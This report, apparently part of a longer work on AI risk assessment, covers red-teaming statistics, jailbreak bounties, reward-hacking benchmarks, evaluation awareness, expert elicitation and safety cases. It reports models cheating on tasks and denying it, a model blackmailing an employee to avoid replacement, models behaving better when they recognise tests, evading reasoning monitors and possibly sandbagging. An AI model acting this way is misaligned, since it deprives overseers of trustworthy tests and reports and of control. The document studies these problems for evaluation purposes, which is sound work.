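Most large exercises use an AI model as the judge. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 answers that people had labelled. It missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. It missed a third of the successes in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, so comparing its results for the two fields would make biology look safer than it was.

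False alarms matter more when successes are rare. Suppose a judge with these error rates examines 10,000 attempts, of which 10 succeeded. It flags about 8 of the 10, plus about 230 failed attempts, so the reported success rate is 2.4% when the true rate is 0.1%. Requiring an attack to work on 75% of requests largely avoids this problem, since scattered errors rarely add up to that many. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, describes the error rates of the judge in an early version of its own jailbreak test as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

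Even a judge that correctly identifies every compliant answer may not measure how dangerous those answers are. Timm and colleagues counted answers that were specific and relevant, but didn't check whether the instructions were correct or how much they would help an attacker.

### Why the rate is not a bound

Red-teamers choose unusual inputs instead of a random sample of real use, so a 3% success rate for their attacks doesn't mean that 3% of customers' queries will cause harm. Other attackers may succeed even if all of the red team's attacks fail.

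Timm and colleagues drew their random attacks from over 100 million possible combinations. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random draws shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. Even if the judge made no mistakes, 300,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The bound doesn't cover attacks made from other components, or attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which the study left out.

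A red-teaming exercise that finds no failures can soon be followed by one that does, as Anthropic found in early 2025. The company had added classifiers, separate AI systems that filter a model's inputs and outputs, to a version of Claude. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February, Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for about a week. Over an estimated 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to break it, and four of them passed all eight levels of the test, one with a universal jailbreak.

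The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the updated version refused fewer harmless questions, which may have made it easier to break. But the second result should not have been surprising, because under the formula for an assessor who starts with no knowledge, 3,000 hours without a success give only a 45% chance that another 3,700 hours will also produce none.

Defences that were tested only against fixed attacks have done worse. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to each of 12 recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports gave failure rates near zero.

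A rate can also go out of date after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly runs 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly stable results over a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

### What a red-team rate is good for

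Red-teaming is most clearly useful for finding faults. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model, including one without the separate biological filters. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models had refused such requests without filters. SecureBio reported this on October 30, four days after getting access. By November 6 it had updated versions to test, and the corrected model refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

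The versions with all their safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault and left customers dependent almost entirely on the filters. The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI by then knew which behaviour SecureBio had tested. New requests of the same kind would test the repair better.

Rates are also useful for comparing systems tested under the same conditions. In the FAR.AI study, the weak points of Grok and Gemini ranked in nearly the same order under random and expert attacks, although the expert's success rates were much higher. Comparing Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 also showed that safeguards had improved in biology, where the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for the older model and none for the newer one. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many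 as Grok 4.3.

The ranking can still depend on the attack, so testing with only one can lead to the wrong general conclusion. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open model with a version that had received extra safety training. The training lowered one kind of attack's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75%, but raised another's from 36% to 67%.

### Cheating rates without an attacker

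Similar tests can measure how often a model misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test places each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

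GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can therefore separate the best models from the worst, but it can't rank models with similar scores. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

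Other tests of cheating give very different figures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator, since the rate among successful runs is naturally higher than the rate among all runs.

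The cheating rate also depended on the instructions. It fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more under some of the added instructions. A developer that tests with strict instructions and then lets customers write their own is therefore testing a different system from the one customers will use. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated can't replace reading the logs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and all five cheated, but most wouldn't admit it when asked.

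### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, weakens every test of behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in use. If it recognises every test, the testers will measure zero, however many tests they run.

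Red-teaming can also overstate how often a model will misbehave in deployment. A model may cheat in a test because it treats the task as a puzzle in which nobody can get hurt, and behave better when it believes the files it is working on belong to someone.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a later study of four models on coding tasks, also found that Claude Opus 4 commented in its reasoning on whether it was being tested.

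The problem has continued with newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of the card. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes its 0.8% cheating rate harder to interpret, because the model may rarely cheat or may often recognise the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can recognise an artificial scenario it has never seen.

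Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. That count misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and training a model not to mention tests could lower the count without changing whether it recognises them. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from records of real work.

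Researchers can also try to suppress a model's internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is evidence that the ordinary test results were too favourable, but that conclusion depends on the researchers having found the right internal activity and disturbed nothing else.

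### Effort as a release standard

Since the success rate depends so much on the budget, some researchers would instead report the effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the idea from computer security, where the work factor is the computational effort an attacker needs to break a system. They compare a model that complies with a harmful request at once with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. The attack success rate within ten tries is 100% for both, but the second model takes ten times as many tries to break.

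The experiments measured effort as the total number of arithmetic operations in an attack. For two models from one family, the kind of attack that needed the least computation succeeded on 99% and 94% of requests within ten steps, which makes the models look about equally weak. But reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model. Part of that difference arises because the measure includes the computation the target uses to answer, and a larger model uses more regardless of its safeguards. Someone attacking a hosted service would care more about the price per query and the risk of losing the account.

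FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures jailbreaking effort in dollars. Finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools and random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000, if this method could find one at all. These amounts assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more reliable for comparing models than as market prices.

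A regulator could turn such measurements into a rule. For example, a developer could release a model with dangerous biological abilities only after an independent team, with $1 million and full knowledge of the safeguards, had failed to find a universal jailbreak. The developer would know in advance which test it had to pass. The regulator could set the budget according to the attackers in the threat model and raise it as models became more capable. Testers could also finish checking this requirement before release, unlike a bound on all possible failures.

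Existing proposals contain parts of such a rule. FAR.AI's minimum standard requires a model to withstand a set of widely available attacks that other companies' safeguards already stop. Failing is strong evidence of poor safeguards, but FAR.AI states that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards. It also asks for the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, since a model that refuses everything would pass any attack test. The results would inform "safeguard levels" matched to different kinds of attacker.

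If a red team finds no successful attack, the minimum cost it can claim for one is less than what it spent searching. If successes arrive at a constant rate per dollar spent, the rule of three applies to dollars as it does to test runs. A team that spends $1 million and finds nothing can then conclude, with 95% confidence, that a success costs at least about $330,000 on average. Attackers who learn as they go, or who have a better idea than the testers, may need to spend much less.

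A jailbreak may also cost much more to find than to use. If one person spends $300,000 finding a jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else can use it for free. A good standard would therefore have to consider how far a jailbreak spreads and how quickly the developer can block it. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

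How much an attack must cost to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A few thousand dollars may stop a bored teenager, but it wouldn't stop a government. The gain depends in turn on the model's abilities, and testers may be unable to find an upper limit to those. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish one. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, so a strict standard for one developer may reduce the total risk very little while less protected models of similar ability remain available.

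An effort standard is still useful despite these objections. A model that anyone can break for $58 shouldn't be released with abilities that could help kill thousands of people, and testers can identify such a model at low cost. The standard is less useful for showing that a model is safe enough, particularly when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. It also applies only to misuse. Misalignment involves no outside attacker whose budget a regulator could specify, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass however much the testers spent.

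## Structured expert judgement

Red-teamers can measure how often a model gives out dangerous instructions, but not how many people would act on them, how many attempts would succeed or how many victims there would be. There are no records of these figures for a harm that has never happened, so someone has to estimate them. Structured expert judgement is a way to do this with a panel of specialists.

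*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the growing use of expert estimates as partly a way to make up for evaluations that measure a model's abilities but not the resulting risk. Judgement can't replace data altogether, because experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or past incidents to start from.

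The nuclear industry has long relied on structured expert judgement. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

### Delphi rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It has four steps:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same question and briefing.
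2. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, without consulting the others.
3. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values.
4. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Experts give their first estimates alone so that they don't follow whoever speaks first. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The whole panel may still settle on the same mistake, so agreement at the end doesn't prove that the answer is right. The method is also slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A developer that replaces its model every few months might get the answer for one version just as it releases the next.

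Several AI studies use a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their answers openly to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and estimate again. They don't have to agree, because the organiser combines the final estimates mathematically.

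### Cooke's method

In both procedures, an expert who is often confidently wrong usually counts as much as one who is mostly right. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that weights experts by their performance. The organiser mixes the real questions with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, each expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

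If an expert's stated uncertainty is accurate, then on 20 calibration questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert with accurate uncertainty would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the expected pattern exactly scores 1. An expert with two true answers below the low value and two above the high value scores about 0.6, and one with five below and five above scores about 0.0001.

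Cooke's method also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. Otherwise an expert could do fairly well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration usually matters far more. Even if the expert who scored 0.0001 for calibration were three times as informative as the expert who scored 0.6, the better-calibrated expert would have over a thousand times the weight. The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

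The method needs calibration questions that resemble the real ones, and such questions are scarce for unprecedented catastrophes. An organiser can test a flood specialist on past floods, but there are no past AI-enabled pandemics to ask about, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Questions about ordinary cybercrime or benchmark scores have known answers, but someone has to judge whether skill at answering them carries over to questions about catastrophes.

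Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose an expert says that each of 1,000 unrelated events has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and none of them happens. By the rule of three, this shows only that the true average is probably below 3 in 1,000. Many quantities in a risk estimate can't be checked at all, because they describe an imagined situation, such as an attacker with a given level of skill using a given model. Lorenz and Fritz point out that any single real attack would be consistent with a wide range of success rates.

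### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a release causes a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The plain average is

(0.1% + 1% + 20%)/3 ≈ 7%.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1 to 395,604, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 73, a probability of about 1.3%. If the developer may release the model only when the risk is below 5%, it could do so using the geometric mean but not the plain average, even though both use the same three estimates.

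| Experts' estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1% (third expert left out) | 0.55% | 0.3% | 0.55% |

The plain average depends mostly on the highest estimate and hardly changes when the lowest one falls a hundredfold. A very low estimate has much more influence on the geometric mean. The median does not depend on how extreme the outer estimates are.

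Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. The right way to combine estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If all three understand the danger in roughly the same way and differ because small probabilities are hard to guess, the geometric mean is reasonable, since it stops one large guess from determining the result. But if they disagree about how the world works, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the plain average, 7%. Disagreements about advanced AI are often of this kind, so the plain average is probably the better choice for a deployment decision unless someone can show that the highest estimate is mistaken.

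The choice of pooling rule doesn't affect the decision when every estimate is on the same side of the limit. All three experts' estimates exceed the limit of 1 in 10,001 from the break-even example, so no pooling rule would permit the release.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI has used the IDEA protocol to convert AI test results into estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and made an estimate for each, assuming it was the hardest task the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours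 to solve these tasks. The baseline chance of success, for a group without a model, was 25%.

The experts raised this to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought such a model would greatly help criminals who lacked its skills. The other thought it would add little, because real malware development is much messier than a set exercise. More Cybench results wouldn't have settled the disagreement, which was about what the results meant. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real harm, such as uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without a model.

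The organisers invited 20 experts. Only seven answered every question, and the organisers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had only 15 minutes for each task.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into factors, and use crime data to estimate each factor without AI. They then choose relevant benchmarks, ask experts how each factor would change with a model's score, and combine the answers by simulation. For cyberattacks, the expected yearly damage is

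attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If the experts think a model would raise each of the four factors by half, their estimate rises to about $51 million. Errors multiply too, so experts who overestimate every factor by half will overestimate the damage about fivefold.

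The chance that an attack succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step, so the problem of independence arises again. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when the same skill decides all three. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI's method reduces this problem by having experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did.

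*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required about 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

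In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two it fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original crime estimates, which lowered the average. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

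Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with AI models, including as facilitator. They tested their AI panels by having them estimate how often various AI agents succeeded on three hacking benchmarks, where the answers were known. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while predicting the other agents' average success rate was off by 12 to 20. The ranges the models gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

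An AI panel is cheap enough to run again whenever the evidence changes. When an AI panel disagreed with the human experts in the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced the disagreement to an ambiguous question, reworded it and repeated the exercise. But Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because a system much like the one under assessment would be estimating its own risk. A model that recognised the purpose of the exercise might also skew its answers.

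### Forecasts compared with results

A few forecasts about AI risk are tied closely enough to a measurable outcome to be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

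Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' figures then implied a fivefold increase in risk. A smaller increase would also be reasonable, because the early success might mean the test was easier, or less relevant to real laboratory work, than the experts had thought.

A later experiment supports that caution. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and others only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast for the group with language models was 27%, but only 5.2% of that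 group completed them. In the internet-only group, 6.6% did, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Virologists made the worst predictions, with a median of 40% for the group with language models, compared with 16% for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The samples were small, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. Forecasters in the two studies also made errors in opposite directions. They expected AI to pass a difficult biology test later than it did, and to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. The risk of an epidemic depends on both, so raising or lowering every expert estimate would not correct these errors. Much more capable models have since replaced those tested in the laboratory.

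### The existential-risk tournament

Debate doesn't always bring experts closer together. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run danger from AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

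Overall accuracy so far gives little basis for choosing between superforecasters and specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 of 172 questions that now have known answers. Specialists gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. On four AI benchmarks, they gave it an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. They also gave an 8.6% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, compared with 2.3% from superforecasters. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology.

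The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risks, so neither the pessimists nor the optimists can cite a better record. This may be partly because forecasters can do well on short-range questions by expecting little to change, which doesn't help them judge how likely a catastrophe is. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued.

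The same caution applies to AI forecasters. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, doesn't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. In Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, AI and human panels disagreed most about distant outcomes and unbounded quantities, where every panel was also least certain. Forecasters with a good short-range record can still help estimate the parts of a risk that will soon be observable, such as next year's benchmark scores. Pooling forecasts helps there too. The tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical participant's.

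### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can justify a probability by counting similar past events, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events to count and no established theory to calculate from. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and putting a number on it can make speculation look like measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of possible risks.

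The argument is strongest for rare events, because experience does little to separate good forecasters of them from bad ones. Suppose one expert estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 90%. Ten years without one would therefore be only slight evidence for the first expert, even though the estimates differ tenfold.

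Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events can still be useful for policy. Stating a probability makes a forecaster accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. The tournament results weaken this argument, because forecasters' accuracy about AI progress hasn't yet shown whose view of the long-run risk to trust.

Refusing to state a number hides the judgement about risk without removing it, because someone still has to approve or reject a release, and approving it assumes that the risk is acceptably low. Partly for this reason, Stelling and colleagues want companies to state how much risk they accept. Unreliable estimates also count against confident claims of safety. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, a developer can't claim to know that it is below 0.01%.

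This reply justifies writing the number down, but it doesn't make the number more accurate. A panel's estimate can show which disagreement matters most, but it is weak evidence that a catastrophic risk is below a strict limit, particularly when the experts differ by a factor of 200, as in the pooling example.

### Choosing the experts

The choice of panel can change the result as much as the choice of pooling rule. In the same example, leaving out the most worried expert lowers the plain average from 7% to 0.55%, and adding a second expert who says 20% raises it to about 10%. A panel can be skewed even when nobody is being dishonest. People who fear a danger may be more likely to study it, so a panel of specialists may be too pessimistic. A panel of company employees may be too optimistic, because people who think the work is reckless are less likely to take the job.

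Few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of harm, and most of those invited to SaferAI's studies didn't complete them. Nobody knows whether those who didn't would have given similar answers to those who did. With so few candidates, organisers also find it hard to keep everyone's roles separate. In the Cybench pilot, one of the paper's authors also participated.

Experts who work for the developer, or hope for its next contract, have a more serious conflict of interest because they have a financial reason to give low estimates. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they also sell services to. Some suggested that developers should produce the basic risk estimates and that outside evaluators should challenge them using their own information. The workshop also considered an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental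 Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent research groups, but participants warned that governments and companies would press it to understate the risk.

An organiser can make manipulation harder by publishing the criteria for selecting experts and the pooling rule before anyone gives an estimate. Afterwards, the organiser should publish every individual estimate, without names if necessary, along with each expert's reasons and any financial ties. A regulator could then recalculate the result under another pooling rule, or without the experts who have a stake in the release, and check whether it still falls below the limit.

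## Safety cases

A safety case explains why the evidence about a model is sufficient to show that it is safe enough to release, and sets out the explanation so that other people can check each step. The explanation is needed because a developer may have proofs about its software, a clean test record, red-team results and an expert panel's estimate, and still not have shown that the model is safe enough.

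British industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the nuclear industry, which began using them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Before safety cases, companies in industries such as energy and transport usually had to follow set design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics complained after a series of accidents that these rules didn't encourage companies to examine their systems' safety comprehensively. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This is attractive for AI because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

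### Objective, argument, evidence and scope

The objective is what the developer must show, and the argument is the chain of claims connecting the objective to the evidence. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case meant to show that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and if the model improves by more than that, the developer has to prepare a new case. The evidence includes test results, a red-team report and a record of how experts chose the limits on dangerous abilities. It is hard to see how such evidence could support a figure of 1 in 10 million, but Buhl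 and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration.

A safety case applies to one system, whereas a company's safety policy covers all its advanced models. Showing that the company followed its policy is therefore only part of the case. If the policy allows the release of any model that scores below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, the company must also argue that models scoring below that level are safe enough.

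*Safety Case Development* points out that detailed analysis in a long written report can obscure the main argument, so engineers often draw the argument as a tree. There are two common notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the tree consists of goals (claims), strategies (explanations of how a goal splits into smaller ones) and solutions (references to evidence). In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), engineers build the tree from a few standard steps. They can split a claim into parts, replace it with a claim that is easier to measure, or support it directly with evidence. A step may also need a side-claim stating why the conclusion follows.

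An engineer could draw most arguments in either notation. GSN is particularly common in the British military. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN.

### A short case about biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The claim needs definitions before anyone can test it. Here, a novice is someone with no laboratory training, and the model materially helps if it raises the share of novices who succeed by at least half, compared with novices who have only the internet. The claim covers public access to one version of the model for six months.

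| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In a trial with harmless laboratory tasks, the model gave novices no material help | Report of a randomised trial |
| The model would help no more with a real weapon than with the harmless tasks | Review by biologists |
| The tasks covered every stage at which the model could help | Review by biosecurity specialists |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Tests of a version trained not to refuse |
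| Better prompts and tools will not make the model materially more helpful within six months | Forecast based on earlier models |

If all five premises are true, the claim follows. The evidence for the premises comes from the other standards, since the trial is a statistical test and the reviews are expert judgement.

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence. Suppose the trial had 75 novices in each group, and four in each group finished. The groups did equally well, but with such small numbers the model could still have doubled the novices' chance of success. To have a good chance of ruling out even a 50% increase in the success rate, the developer would need roughly 1,000 novices in each group. If the developer chose easier tasks, which half of the novices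 could finish without the model, about 50 novices in each group would be enough. But easier tasks are less like making a weapon, so it would be less clear whether the result applies to making one.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the model may have recognised the trial as a test and given poor advice on purpose. If so, the trial's figures would still be accurate, but they would be weak evidence of how much the model could help a real attacker.

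A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that the claim is false, such as a second trial in which novices with the model did three times as well as those without it.

The developer can respond to a defeater by refuting it, changing the model or the claim, or recording it as a remaining doubt. If the second trial is sound, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. It might still argue that filters prevent novices from using that ability, but that argument needs different evidence.

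### Inability, safeguards and trust

The biological example is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. Barrett and colleagues thought in early 2025 that inability arguments might be adequate for the models then available. Such arguments have since become harder to make, because they depend on an upper limit to what the model can do, and METR couldn't find one for Claude Mythos 5 on software tasks.

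In a safeguards argument, often called a control argument, the developer accepts that the system is capable of causing harm and claims that the measures around it prevent that harm. The evidence can include red-team results, tests of monitors and proofs about the software that confines the model. The safeguards have to stop outsiders from misusing the system and, to protect against misalignment, have to work even if the model itself tries to get around them.

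In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but won't. This argument is the hardest of the three to support by testing, because a trustworthy model and a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can produce the same results. Barrett and colleagues also mention deference arguments, in which the developer relies on the judgement of AI systems it already has reason to trust. Any error in those reasons would carry over to every model these systems approve.

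A real safety case can combine these arguments. Anthropic has published one about its own models, and Google DeepMind's safety policy provides for them. But Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities, and that developers would first need new safety techniques.

### How confidence moves through an argument

If the developer is 95% confident in each of the five premises about biological weapons, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is

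0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

The other 23% is the chance that at least one premise is false. The model might still be harmless in that case, but this argument would no longer show it.

When the doubts aren't independent, the developer can add them instead. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so the chance that all five premises are true is at least 75%, however the doubts are related.

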